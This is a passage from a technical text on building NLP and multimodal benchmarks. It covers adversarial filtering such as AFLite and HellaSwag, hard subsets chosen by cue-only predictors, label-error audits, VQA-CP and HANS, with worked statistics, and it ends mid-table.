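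People got 88% of SWAG right, and the best models at the time got less than 60%. BERT soon reached 86%. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) trained and tested BERT on the endings alone, and it still got 74.8%. When they also shuffled the words in each ending, it got 60.4%. The filter had removed the cues its own classifiers could detect, but the endings still contained others that BERT could use.

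The same team replaced SWAG with HellaSwag, which used GPT-1 to generate wrong endings and BERT-Large to filter them. With endings from SWAG's older language model, filtering never got BERT's accuracy below about 75%, but with GPT-1's endings it fell below 30%.

A wrong ending may pass the filter because it is actually a good ending. After filtering, people got only about 60% of HellaSwag's video questions right. Replacing the machine-written endings that crowd workers flagged as realistic raised human accuracy to 94%. On the finished dataset, which also includes passages from the how-to site WikiHow, BERT-Large scored 47.3% and people scored 95.6%.

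### AFLite, step by step

AFLite removes whole items, so it doesn't need the large supply of replacement endings that SWAG's method does. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) introduced AFLite in *WINOGRANDE*, a dataset of questions about who or what a sentence refers to. In one question, Robert woke up at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, and the model has to choose which of them had less time to get ready for school. Crowd workers wrote the questions in pairs called twins. The twin of this question has "more" instead of "less", which changes the answer from Robert to Samuel.

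With the settings from WinoGrande, AFLite works like this:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 of the 53,000 items and set those items aside. Use the model to turn each of the other 47,000 into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
2. Pick 10,000 items at random and train a linear classifier on their embeddings. A linear classifier gives each number a weight and adds up the results. Use it to predict the answers to all the other items.
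3. Do this 64 times, with a new random split each time.
4. Compute each item's predictability score.
5. Remove the 500 items with the highest scores, but only if their scores are at least 0.75.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 on what is left. Stop when fewer than 500 items reach 0.75, or when no more than 10,000 items remain.

The predictability score of an item i uses only the classifiers that did not train on it:

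p(i) = (number of correct predictions for i) / (number of predictions for i).

In the first round, an item has a 37 in 47 chance of staying out of a given training sample, so about 50 of the 64 classifiers make a prediction for it. If 42 of them are right, its score is 42/50 = 0.84. That is above the threshold, so AFLite removes the item if it is also among the top 500. An item that 36 classifiers get right scores 0.72 and stays, though a later round may remove it. Scores get noisier as the dataset shrinks. When 12,800 items are left, only about 14 classifiers make a prediction for each one, so a single prediction moves the score by 0.07.

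AFLite left 12,282 items, about a quarter of the original set. On the test portion of these, RoBERTa scored 79.1% and people scored 94.0%.

### What AFLite did to SNLI

In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) applied AFLite to existing datasets. The table shows their main results on SNLI. The random subset controls for having less training data.

| | All 550,000 training items | Random 92,000 | Filtered 92,000 |
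|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

RoBERTa's 30-point drop clearly isn't due to the smaller training set. The hypothesis-only score also fell a lot, to 48.5%, so filtering removed many items with cues, but it's hard to say how many remain. That score is still well above a third, but the filtered data contain many more neutral items than contradictions, so always answering "neutral" would probably beat a third too.

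They also trained RoBERTa on a larger filtered set of 182,000 items and tested it on other inference datasets. Three of the tests come from HANS, whose hypotheses reuse the premise's words without following from it.

| Outside test | All of SNLI | Random 182,000 | Filtered 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, same words in a different order | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| HANS, hypothesis is a run of words from the premise | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
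| HANS, hypothesis is a complete phrase from the premise | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |
| World knowledge and common sense | 51.8% | 56.4% | 53.9% |
| Stress test, competence | 77.9% | 68.4% | 79.1% |
| Stress test, typos and other noise | 79.8% | 78.6% | 79.5% |

Filtering helped most on HANS, although some of those scores varied by around 15 points between training runs. On world knowledge, the random subset did better than the filtered one. The full dataset did worst of the three even though it contains every item AFLite removed, so the filtered subset's lower score must have some cause other than the loss of items that teach facts about the world.

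Filtering also had limited benefit for training in image recognition. On a set of unusual photographs, a model trained on a filtered 40% of ImageNet scored 10.4%, compared with 8.5% for a random 40% and 20.6% for the whole dataset.

### Predictable items aren't always flawed

AFLite removes the items its classifiers can predict, whether the classifiers use an artifact or a true regularity. It works as an artifact detector only if a linear classifier can easily learn the artifacts but not the real task.

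Le Bras and colleagues showed that filtering works when this condition holds. They made artificial data in which each point's label depended on which of several concentric rings it was in, a pattern that a linear classifier can't learn. They then added an artifact that a linear classifier could learn. On the version with the widest gap between rings, filtering cut a linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%, but the accuracy of a more flexible model, which could learn the rings, only fell from 97.0% to 90.7%.

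Artifacts and real regularities are harder to separate in language datasets. AFLite's embeddings come from a RoBERTa model already fine-tuned on the task, and fine-tuning shapes those embeddings so that a simple final layer can predict the answer from them. An item with a high score may therefore contain an artifact, or RoBERTa may have learned to answer it from real regularities.

The removed items include both kinds. For example, AFLite removed an SNLI item whose premise describes a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand and whose hypothesis is "A man smiles." Short, general hypotheses like this are a known cue for entailment, but the inference is also valid. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove items that are genuinely easy.

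In WinoGrande, AFLite removed a pair of sentences about a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because it found "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues object that a model can match the positive word "exciting" with the positive word "loved". They are right, but people also love things because they find them exciting, and a competent reader would use this to answer the question. They raise a similar objection to a question from an older dataset, in which lions ate zebras because "they" are predators. The link between lions and predators is a fact about the world. Excluding questions that rely on it is reasonable if the benchmark is meant to require more than word association, which was the aim of the test that inspired WinoGrande, but the reason is then what the benchmark is meant to measure, not an error in the data.

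Removing items one at a time can also break up twin questions, which are a better safeguard. A model that always picks the lions gets the "predators" question right but gets its twin, where the zebras are "meaty", wrong. AFLite sometimes removed only one question from a pair, and about a third of the questions in the filtered WinoGrande no longer have a twin.

The training results are the strongest sign that AFLite removed useful material. RoBERTa scored only at chance on WinoGrande after training on the 9,248 items that AFLite kept, but 74.7% on the same test after training on 10,234 items drawn from both the kept and the removed items. The test contained only items that had survived the filter, so the removed items probably taught the model something about the task rather than just artifacts, though it's also possible that training only on hard items fails.

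### Eighteen filters, eighteen rankings

The choice of filter model strongly affects which model scores highest. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran AFLite with each of 18 language models as the filter, on two inference datasets and two common-sense datasets. They filtered only the evaluation items, then scored all 18 models on what remained.

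Stronger filters made the items harder for nearly every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the unfiltered MultiNLI items, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The models' ranking changed from filter to filter, especially on the inference datasets. Some of these changes are probably noise, since all the models ended up between about 35% and 45% on those datasets, where a few items could reverse the order of two models.

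When Phang and colleagues used a model to filter a benchmark and then scored a separately fine-tuned copy of that model, the copy typically fell several places in the ranking and never rose. Noise doesn't explain this pattern, so a ranking on a filtered benchmark is biased against the filter model and any other model built on the same base model.

Filtering also kept a disproportionate number of items that people disagree about. Five people had labeled each item in the two inference datasets. Their average agreement on the remaining items fell as the filter got stronger, while agreement on the items removed in the first round was consistently high. One SNLI item that AFLite kept in the 2020 study has a premise about an older gentleman speaking at a podium and the hypothesis "A man giving a speech". It is labeled neutral, but many people would call it an entailment. A model that predicts entailment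 gets the item wrong, so the filter treats it as hard. Items like this probably account for some of the drop in human accuracy on the filtered SNLI.

### Is a harder benchmark a better one?

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that finding items current models fail on is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark. A filter can remove all the items that test a skill the task requires because the filter model has already mastered that skill. A later model that lacks the skill would then not score any lower for it.

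They also point out that filtering rewards models for being different from the filter model, even if they are no better. Suppose models A and B each get 900 of 1,000 questions right, with no mistakes in common. If a designer filters with A, keeping only the questions it missed, A scores 0% and B scores 100%, although the two were equally good. Real filters are less extreme, but the fall in rank that Phang and colleagues found is in the same direction.

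Bowman and Dahl would keep the easy items, improve the labels, and make the datasets larger. But the size needed grows as models improve. A few thousand items are typically enough to tell 80% accuracy from 81%. Bowman and Dahl estimate that telling 98% from 98.1%, the same relative reduction in errors, takes about a hundred times as many. The usual margin-of-error formula gives a factor closer to 12, but that still means tens of thousands of carefully checked items. Filtering is attractive because it avoids the need for such large datasets.

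Its defenders have other arguments. Le Bras and colleagues note that a filter can find cues nobody noticed, while methods aimed at particular cues can only remove those that researchers have thought of. The *HellaSwag* paper argues that benchmarks have to evolve along with models, and that a task is solved only when nobody can build a new version that models fail.

Evidence also suggests that the difficulty isn't specific to the filter model. BERT-Large was HellaSwag's filter and still scored higher than every other model tested at release. Filtering SNLI with a much weaker model than RoBERTa lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 92.6% to 78.9%. These results don't show that the items are hard for the right reason, because an item with the wrong label is also hard for every good model.

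### How HellaSwag has aged

The filtered datasets didn't stay hard for long. BERT nearly matched people on SWAG soon after the dataset was released. On HellaSwag, the best model scored 47.3% in 2019. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of about 92% on the same benchmark for Qwen 2.5 32B, a mid-sized open model that is now outdated.

The same model scored about 70% when the researchers removed the context and left only the endings. Random guessing would give 25%. All ten models in one comparison got the same 18% of questions right without the context.

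Much of the problem seems to come from the wrong endings. Chizhov and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check every question in the public evaluation set, and compared a sample of its judgments with those of two people. Gemini found grammar or spelling errors in the wrong endings of 68.6% of questions, but in only 24.1% of the correct endings. It judged at least one wrong ending utterly implausible in 85.1% of questions. One such ending recommends changing a car seat's color with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". BERT-Large couldn't reliably identify GPT-1's writing in 2019, but newer models evidently can.

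Rejecting some of these endings arguably takes common sense, as it did with the absurd endings in CODAH. Chizhov and colleagues are stricter and hold that a wrong ending should be implausible only given the context. That seems right for HellaSwag, whose stated task is to choose what follows from a description. In any case, the repetition of "vinyl" is a quirk of an old language model, not a fact about car seats.

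Their main result is that about 68% of predictions stay the same without the context. For large models, this is weaker evidence of ignoring the context than it seems. A model that is right 92% of the time with the context and 70% without it would give the same answer on about 65% of questions even if its two sets of answers were unrelated, and Qwen 2.5 32B did so on 70%. For the small model Llama 3.2 1B, the expected figure is only 36% and the observed one is 69%, which is much stronger evidence that it ignores the context. Accuracy without the context is easier to interpret for both large and small models.

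WinoGrande did better on this test. Without the question text, Gemma 3 12B scored 49.8%, about chance for two options. The options are single words, which leaves little room for absurd or ungrammatical writing. But the model scored only 58.9% with the full text, so it may not have been good enough at the task to pick up on a cue.

### Pruning VSI-Bench

Newer methods filter items using models given only part of each one. Brown and colleagues propose Iterative Bias Pruning, which follows AFLite's loop but computes each question's bias score with a predictor that isn't given the video, as in their Test-set Stress-Test. It removes the highest-scoring questions in batches and recomputes the scores after each batch, since removing questions changes which of the others are predictable. It stops when it has removed a set number of questions or when no score is above a threshold.

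This avoids AFLite's main weakness, because any cue that replaces the video is a problem in a test of vision, whatever its origin.

Brown and colleagues also released VSI-Bench-Debiased, a smaller version of VSI-Bench. They removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions using hand-written rules for each question type rather than Iterative Bias Pruning. The rules use statistics about the answers, such as how close an object's size is to the average for its kind. The video model that Brown and colleagues had fine-tuned on similar questions scored 32.0 blind on the smaller version, down from 44.7, and 48.7 with the video, down from 57.1.

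Removing easy questions should lower the scores both with and without the video, so the gap between them is a more useful measure because it shows how much the video adds. The control is to remove the same number of questions at random.

| Questions removed | Share removed | Gap between video and blind scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12.4 |
| By hand-written rules | 54% | 16.7 |
| By Iterative Bias Pruning within each question type | 54% | 14.1 to 14.7 |
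| At random | 54% | 12.2 to 12.4 |
| By Iterative Bias Pruning within each answer format | 19.5% | 12.4 |
| At random | 19.5% | 12.2 |

The hand-written rules widened the gap most. The automatic method widened it about half as much when it removed the same share of questions. When it removed fewer questions and treated all multiple-choice questions as one group, it did hardly better than chance. The result also depends on the model. For Cambrian-S, a video model built for spatial reasoning, the rules widened the gap from 19.2 to 26.0 points. For four of the other five models, the gap changed by less than a point. The two models with large changes started with the highest blind scores, so those scores had the most room to fall.

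As a negative control, Brown and colleagues pruned MMMU, where their test had found few patterns to learn. Removing 100 questions changed the gap for another multimodal model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, from 6.7 to 7.5. A thousand random removals of 100 questions gave gaps between 4.6 and 8.8, so the pruning had no unusual effect. A negative control should give this result, but this one is weak, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge. The same model's gap also barely changed on VSI-Bench-Debiased, so the model might not have shown an effect on MMMU even if there had been one.

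VSI-Bench-Debiased can't simply replace the original, because the filtering changed what the average score measures. The rules removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Removing questions about objects of typical size presumably also leaves an unusually large share about oddly sized objects, so the set is less representative of ordinary rooms.

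### Choosing a filter and checking its work

A designer should usually give the filter only the part of an item that shouldn't be enough to answer it, such as the hypothesis, the endings or the question without its video. A filter given the whole item will also remove questions that a model answers by doing the intended task. Different filters can flag different questions, so it helps to run more than one. Brown and colleagues' language model flagged 200 VSI-Bench questions for removal and their random forest flagged 1,000, but only 68 were on both lists. Two random lists of those sizes would share about 39. The two methods ranked questions by different scores, which may explain part of the disagreement. The designer should leave models that share a base model with the filter out of the final ranking, or at least mark them.

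Random removal is an easy control to run, and it should remove the same number of items of each question type as the filter does. Otherwise, a change in the gap could come from the new mix of questions. Repeating the random removal many times, as Brown and colleagues did for MMMU, shows how much the gap varies by chance.

People should then review both the flagged items and the ones that survive. They can keep flagged items whose cue is legitimate for the skill being tested, and those that are simply easy, such as "A man smiles" in SNLI. Rewriting an item or balancing its answers is often better than deleting it. Among the surviving items, the main risks are wrong labels and supposedly wrong options that are actually correct. For its Chinese questions, *HellaSwag-Pro* (2025) first scored the wrong endings to screen out any that might be correct, then had human annotators pick the most confusing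 of the rest. If people do noticeably worse on the filtered set than on the original, someone should recheck the labels before blaming the models.

The last step is to run the diagnosis again, because pruning can create a new cue. In a set of 100 counting questions, 52 might have the answer "2" and 20 the answer "3". Removing 45 of the "2" questions leaves 55 questions and raises the accuracy of always answering "3" from 20% to 36%.

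Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, found a similar effect in training. They planted two cues in artificial datasets and trained models to avoid one of them. In a task about synonyms and antonyms, one such method reduced the share of answers that matched the cue to be avoided from 90% to 49%, about chance level, but the share that matched the other cue rose from 75% to nearly 100%.

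Brown and colleagues say that any refined version of a benchmark should go through their test before release, but they did not rerun it on VSI-Bench-Debiased. A rerun should use folds grouped by scene. It should also include a predictor that played no part in the pruning, because the pruning left questions that are hard for the original filter.

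## Scoring models on the items a cue gets wrong

A designer who worries about what filtering removes can keep the whole benchmark and also report a model's accuracy on a hard subset, the items that a cue-only predictor gets wrong.

### Building the subset

Gururangan and colleagues did this for SNLI in 2018. In general terms, the procedure is:

1. Choose the part of the input that shouldn't be enough to answer, such as the hypothesis.
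2. Train a simple predictor on that part of the training items. If the benchmark has no training set, train on some folds of the test set and predict the others, as in the Test-set Stress-Test.
3. Put the test items that the predictor gets right in the easy subset and the ones it misses in the hard subset.
4. Score every model on the full test set and on both parts.

Suppose the predictor gets 700 of 1,000 items right, and a designer uses the split to compare two models:

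| | 700 items the cue predicts | 300 items it misses | All 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 97% (679 right) | 57% (171 right) | 85% |
| Model B | 80% (560 right) | 80% (240 right) | 80% |

Model A leads by 5 points overall but trails by 23 on the hard subset. That subset has 300 items, so each model's score on it has a margin of error of about 5 points, which is too small for chance to explain the reversal.

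### What a reversed ranking shows

It's tempting to conclude that A cheats and B does the task. But if the cue is a world regularity, the items that defy it are rare outside the benchmark too. Let q be the share of items in actual use where the cue gives the right answer. If each model's accuracy on each kind of item stays the same, A's accuracy will be

0.97q + 0.57(1 − q) = 0.57 + 0.40q,

and B's will be 0.80 whatever q is. The two are equal at q = 0.575. If the cue really holds 70% of the time, A is the better model for most purposes. If the cue is an artifact that elsewhere matches the answer only half the time, A falls to 77% and B is better. The split can't tell a designer which of these is the case, because q depends on the world outside the dataset.

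A gap in accuracy between the two parts isn't always a fault either, because competent readers who rely on a true regularity also miss some exceptions. The items the cue gets wrong may also be harder for unrelated reasons. Having people answer a sample from both parts helps, because a gap in human accuracy suggests that the cue isn't the only difference. The designer still has to change the cue and see whether A's answers change to find out whether A relies on it.

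### SNLI's hard subset since 2018

The first three models in the table are neural networks that were strong in 2018. The RoBERTa score on the full test set comes from *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020). The last two rows come from *Don't Learn, Ground* (Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues, 2025) and are based on samples of 276 easy and 285 hard items.

| Model | Full test set | Easy | Hard |
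|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |
| RoBERTa | 91.7% | not given | 82.7% |
| RoBERTa, on the samples | not given | 98.9% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o, on the samples | not given | 96.3% | 85.6% |

The 2018 models scored 21 to 23 points lower on the hard items, but their ranking stayed the same. The GPT-4o version dates from May 2024 and is long outdated. Current models probably do better on both parts.

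GPT-4o's 11-point gap is harder to explain than RoBERTa's, because RoBERTa was fine-tuned for language inference and GPT-4o is a general-purpose model. GPT-4o may have seen SNLI during pretraining. The hard items may also be less clear. GPT-4o's largest drop was on neutral items, from 94.3% to 74.3%, and people often disagree about whether a plausible detail is neutral or entailed.

Ignatev and colleagues also replaced every premise with "Something is happening" and kept the original labels. RoBERTa then matched the label on 51.4% of the easy items and 28.1% of the hard ones. A careful reader would call nearly every hypothesis neutral given that premise, and would score about a third on both the easy and hard items. RoBERTa's 23-point gap therefore shows that its answers still depended on the hypotheses.

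A subset that is hard for one cue can still contain other cues. A rule that ranks the hypotheses for a premise by how many words they share with it scored 39.1% on the easy sample and 44.6% on the hard one. Ignatev and colleagues suspect that word overlap is a stronger cue among the hard items, though the difference between the two scores is within the margin of error for samples this small. Both scores are above the 33% expected from guessing.

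### When the cue is silent and when it misleads

The 2018 hard subset contains both items where the hypothesis gives no useful hint and items where it hints at the wrong label. A model that relies on the hypothesis has to guess on the first kind but will be confidently wrong on the second. The easy subset also includes some items with no useful hint, because a predictor that guesses among three labels is right a third of the time.

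Liu and colleagues separated these cases by looking for explicit patterns of up to three words from the hypothesis, possibly with gaps between them. They kept patterns that occur in at least 50 training items and go with one label more than 80% of the time in SNLI, or 70% in MultiNLI. For example, 85.2% of hypotheses containing "video games" are contradictions.

An item is easy if all its patterns point to the correct label and hard if all of them point to other labels. Items with no patterns, or with some that point to the correct label and some that don't, go in neither set. One easy item has a premise about two cats playing on a bed and the hypothesis "The dogs are playing on the bed." Two of its patterns correctly predict contradiction. One hard item has a premise about a bare-chested man fitting his head and arm into a toilet seat ring, and a hypothesis about "a gentleman with no chest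 hair" who wrangles his way through a toilet seat. The word "no" predicts contradiction and "his way" predicts neutral, but the correct label is entailment.

The sets contain 327 and 1,760 SNLI items. The smaller one is presumably the hard set, since patterns this reliable have few exceptions. SNLI's test set has 9,824 items with an agreed label, so we can also calculate each model's accuracy on everything outside the two sets:

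| Model | Patterns agree with the label | All other items (calculated) | Patterns point to other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 97.2% | 82.7% | 58.9% |
| BERT | 98.2% | 89.6% | 71.2% |
| RoBERTa | 98.9% | 90.7% | 75.8% |

RoBERTa scored 8 points higher than its middle-column result when the patterns agreed with the label and 15 points lower when they didn't. All three models also scored lower on these hard items than on the 2018 hard subset, where RoBERTa got 82.7%. This would make sense if that subset contains many items where the cue favors no label instead of the wrong one.

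Liu and colleagues write that an ideally unbiased model should do about equally well on the easy and hard sets. That is a reasonable goal for the cue "video games", but less so for "no", which helps predict contradiction partly because of its meaning.

### Subsets chosen by the models' own errors

Some designers skip the cue-only predictor and call an item hard if the models under test get it wrong. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a subset chosen this way with one built independently. They tested seven models as judges that pick the better of two answers. In each of 2,092 items, one answer contained a planted error. The four types of error, including made-up facts and omitted conditions, were equally common.

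The error-selected subset has the 245 items that at least one of the seven judges got wrong. The constructed subset has 139 items that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote to be harder, adding a small flaw to the correct answer and some true statements to the flawed one. Made-up facts account for 25% of the full set, 28.1% of the constructed subset and 62.0% of the error-selected one.

Much of that last figure seems to come from one weak judge, GPT-4o-mini. It was right on only 12.5% of the made-up facts in the error-selected subset, so its errors must have put many of those items there. A different panel would have produced a different subset, and adding a very weak judge would bring in items the others had answered correctly, raising all their scores.

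Selecting by error also adds less information than it appears to. The subset keeps every item that any judge missed, so each judge makes as many mistakes in it as in the full set, at least with the answers in their original order. The selection therefore spreads the scores out but can't change the overall ranking by number of mistakes. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on omissions by 70.5% to 59.2%, a difference of four or five items out of 39, drawn from 523 omission items in the full set. On the constructed subset, Sonnet led slightly, 36.7% to 33.3%, but with only 30 omission items, neither lead means much.

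### Label errors collect among hard items

Selecting items by error also picks up items where the answer key is wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 two-option items have the wrong label, and a model correctly answers about 97% of the questions. It will miss about 29 of the correctly labeled items and be marked wrong on about 19 of the mislabeled ones. Mislabeled items then make up around 40% of its hard subset, compared with 2% of the benchmark.

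The hard subset contains a much smaller share of mislabeled items when the cue-only predictor is right 70% of the time. The predictor then misses 294 of the 980 correctly labeled items and, if the label errors are unrelated to the cue, 14 of the 20 mislabeled ones, so under 5% of the subset is mislabeled.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for label errors in seven benchmarks using the answers of 114 models. Item response theory comes from educational testing and estimates the ability of test-takers and the properties of questions together. Their version gives the probability that a model m matches the answer key on item i as

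P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the item separates weak from strong models, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The chance of a match starts at c for very weak models and approaches d for very strong ones. Land and Bikel fitted each item once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. If d = 0 fits better, stronger models are increasingly likely to reject the keyed answer, and the item is suspect. Of the 200 most suspect items, 95% had wrong labels according to GPT-5.4, which reviewed the arguments for both answers.

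One of the worst cases is the hard subset of RM-Bench, which tests whether models prefer better responses or just longer and better formatted ones. In the hard items, the keyed response is a concise version and the rejected one is detailed and formatted, so the style cue points to the wrong answer. The audit flagged 32% of the hard chat items, compared with 15% of the easy and 13% of the normal ones. In one item, a user asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The keyed response restates the request in one sentence, while the rejected one contains a working program. Shortening the response removed the content that had made it better, so a judge that picks the longer response is right.

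The problem isn't universal. The audit flagged 3% of RM-Bench's hard mathematics items and 2% of the easy ones, and the rate for safety items barely changed with difficulty. But items that no model gets right are especially suspect. Land and Bikel read the 27 items that every generative model had missed and judged 22 mislabeled and the other five a matter of taste.

A flagged item may still be correctly labeled. Six of 165 expert-written GPQA science questions were flagged, although Land and Bikel treated all of their labels as correct. They suggest that weaker models guessed on these questions while stronger ones chose the same tempting wrong option. A misleading cue could produce that pattern too, so a person has to read the flagged items before any are deleted. The toilet seat item shows why this is worth doing for SNLI. Its "entailment" label looks wrong, because a bare-chested person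 can still have chest hair.

### Sets that a model can solve by reversing the cue

A cue that is wrong on every item in a set is still informative, because a model only has to avoid the answer the cue suggests. Gururangan and colleagues noticed this when they considered removing easy items from SNLI. If the contradictions that contain "no" were removed, the word would appear mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses.

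The best-known example is VQA-CP (VQA under Changing Priors), which splits the questions in VQA v2 differently. Questions are grouped by their first few words and their answer, and each group goes entirely into either training or testing. If "yes" is the usual answer to questions with a certain opening in training, "no" tends to be the usual answer in the test. A model that has learned the common training answers should therefore do badly.

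Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, showed how easy this was to exploit. They drew answers at random, inverting the training frequencies so that common answers became rare. This method ignores the image and all but the first words of the question. They also took an ordinary trained model and discarded its highest-scoring answer to each question. The table compares accuracy on VQA-CP's test set with accuracy on 8,000 questions held out from its training set.

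| Method | Yes/no, test | Yes/no, held out | Numbers, test | Numbers, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers, training frequencies | 25.9% | 70.1% | 9.3% | 32.8% |
| Random answers, inverted frequencies | 83.3% | 55.4% | 49.3% | 11.1% |
| Trained model | 43.0% | 79.5% | 12.2% | 49.6% |
| Trained model, top answer rejected | 82.4% | 44.1% | 27.6% | 25.0% |

On these two kinds of question, inverted guessing beat every published method in Teney and colleagues' comparison. They found that most of those methods relied on knowledge of how VQA-CP was built, often without their designers intending it. VQA-CP had no official validation set, so many researchers tuned their methods on the test set, which favors any method that reverses the training answers. Researchers usually checked ordinary performance by retraining on VQA v2, whose answers are more balanced. A method has less to reverse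 there, so the loss in ordinary accuracy hardly shows.

They recommend scoring the same trained model on both kinds of data, never tuning on the test set, and concentrating on questions whose answers are neither yes/no nor numbers, because inverted guessing is almost never right on those. On these questions, one of their methods, which penalizes correct answers given with a random image, raised test accuracy from 44.0% to 46.0% but lowered held-out accuracy from 55.7% to 53.4%, so even there it is hard to call the result an improvement.

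### Controls, validation and size

A newer benchmark has the same weakness but comes with a way to detect it. *Words Speak Louder?* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) collects 620 video clips in which a speaker's words suggest the wrong sentiment, such as a sarcastic remark that there is no place they would rather be. Qwen2.5-7B got 5.5% of these right from the transcripts alone. Reversing its answers gives 94.4%, still without any sound or picture.

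The score is low partly because Qwen2.5-7B was one of the models used to screen the clips. The best of the models that could also see or hear the clips, all of them small, got 32.7%. Three models were tested on the muted video with and without the transcript, and adding the transcript lowered their accuracy by 46 to 53 points. This is better evidence that the words misled the models, because the clip and the model stay the same.

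The safeguard is another 280 clips in which the words point to the correct answer and a facial expression or gesture suggests the opposite. Reversing the text model's answers gets only 0.7% of these right. If the accuracies on the two sets of clips are averaged with equal weight, following the text model scores about 52% and reversing its answers scores about 48%, so neither strategy does much better than guessing.

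Such controls should come from the same sources as the misleading items. In this benchmark, 510 of the 620 misleading clips come from three collections that supply none of the controls. A model that recognized those collections could answer "negative" for every clip in them and follow the words elsewhere. If 61.9% of those 510 clips are negative, the same share as among all 620, the model would get about half of the misleading clips and nearly all the controls right.

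As with adversarial filtering, screening with a single model disadvantages other models built on the same base model. Wang and colleagues found this in their first version and switched to a panel of four text models from three families. They kept a misleading clip only if at least three models misread its transcript.

Three annotators then judged each clip without seeing its label, first from the transcript, then from the muted video, and finally from the full clip. A misleading clip stayed only if the majority got the sentiment wrong from the transcript and right from the full clip. This protects against the label errors that error-based selection collects, and it confirms that the cue misleads people who have only the words. Of 2,040 candidates, 1,337 passed the panel, and 900 of those passed the annotators. Since the rule guarantees that the majority is right on every remaining clip, Wang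 and colleagues sensibly don't report that result as human accuracy. Measuring human accuracy would require a new group of people.

This checking makes hard subsets small, which widens the margin of error. The margin is at most 3.9 points with 620 clips, but it would be up to 9.2 points with only the 110 misleading clips from the four collections that also supply controls. Reducing it to 3 points takes about 1,070 hard items in the worst case. If the cue gets 30% of items wrong, as in the example of models A and B, the full test set needs about 3,600 items, and more if checking removes some.

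## Breaking accuracy down by class, answer frequency and source

A hard subset needs a predictor that captures the cue. A designer can also split the items by something already known about them, such as the correct label, how common the answer is, or how somebody made the item. If group g makes up a share w_g of the items and the model's accuracy on it is a_g, the overall accuracy is

A = Σ w_g a_g.

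Very different group accuracies can give the same A, and A changes with the shares even if the model stays the same.

### Accuracy per class

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that language inference models predict entailment whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. They built HANS, a set of 30,000 template-based pairs that all have this overlap. The premise entails the hypothesis in half of the pairs ("The lawyer was advised by the actor" and "The actor advised the lawyer") but not in the other half ("The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors"). HANS has only two labels, so "neutral" and "contradiction" both count as non-entailment.

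BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI scored 84% on MultiNLI's test set. The table below shows the same model's confusion table on HANS, calculated from the paper's rounded accuracies.

| Correct label | BERT answered entailment | BERT answered non-entailment | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 14,600 | 400 | 97% |
| Non-entailment | 13,200 | 1,800 | 12% |

BERT's overall accuracy is 55%, close to what random guessing would give, but it labeled 93% of the pairs "entailment". The word-overlap cue raised its accuracy on one class and lowered it almost as much on the other.

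The 97% means little by itself, since a program that always answers "entailment" would score 100% on that class. Selectivity, the measure from the car-wash scenarios, is more informative. BERT answered "entailment" for 97% of the entailed pairs and 88% of the others, a difference of only 9 points.

Learning the cue would have helped BERT on MultiNLI. Among the training items whose hypothesis reuses the premise's words, 2,158 support the overlap rule and 261 contradict it, so the rule is right 89% of the time. If BERT's accuracy on each class in HANS carried over to that mix, it would score about 88% on such items, compared with 55% on HANS. Its actual accuracy may be higher, because in about half of the 261 exceptions the hypothesis leaves out a negation in the premise, which is probably easier to detect than a swapped subject and object.

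People's errors followed a different pattern. Crowd workers got 75% of the entailed pairs and 77% of the non-entailed pairs right. HANS was hard for them, but the similar scores suggest that this probably wasn't because they relied on word overlap. Three linguists averaged 97%.

Accuracy per class can also show when fixing one artifact has introduced another. When McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like items to the training data, BERT scored about 100% on both classes. But in one experiment they left out the entailed passives, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists", which entails "The tourists supported the authors". BERT's accuracy on these fell from 100% to 0%, probably because the remaining passives in the training data were mostly non-entailed.

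### Class accuracy in later models

BERT still behaves this way when researchers retrain it. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025), it scored 52% on HANS and answered "entailment" for 94.7% of the pairs. *UNMASK* (2026) reports 1% to 10% accuracy on the three kinds of non-entailed pairs.

Larger models vary more. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested several models, all now outdated, on balanced samples from HANS. The table averages the models' results over the three kinds of overlap.

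| Model | Solved examples in prompt | Entailment | Non-entailment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 96.4% | 84.5% | 90.5% |
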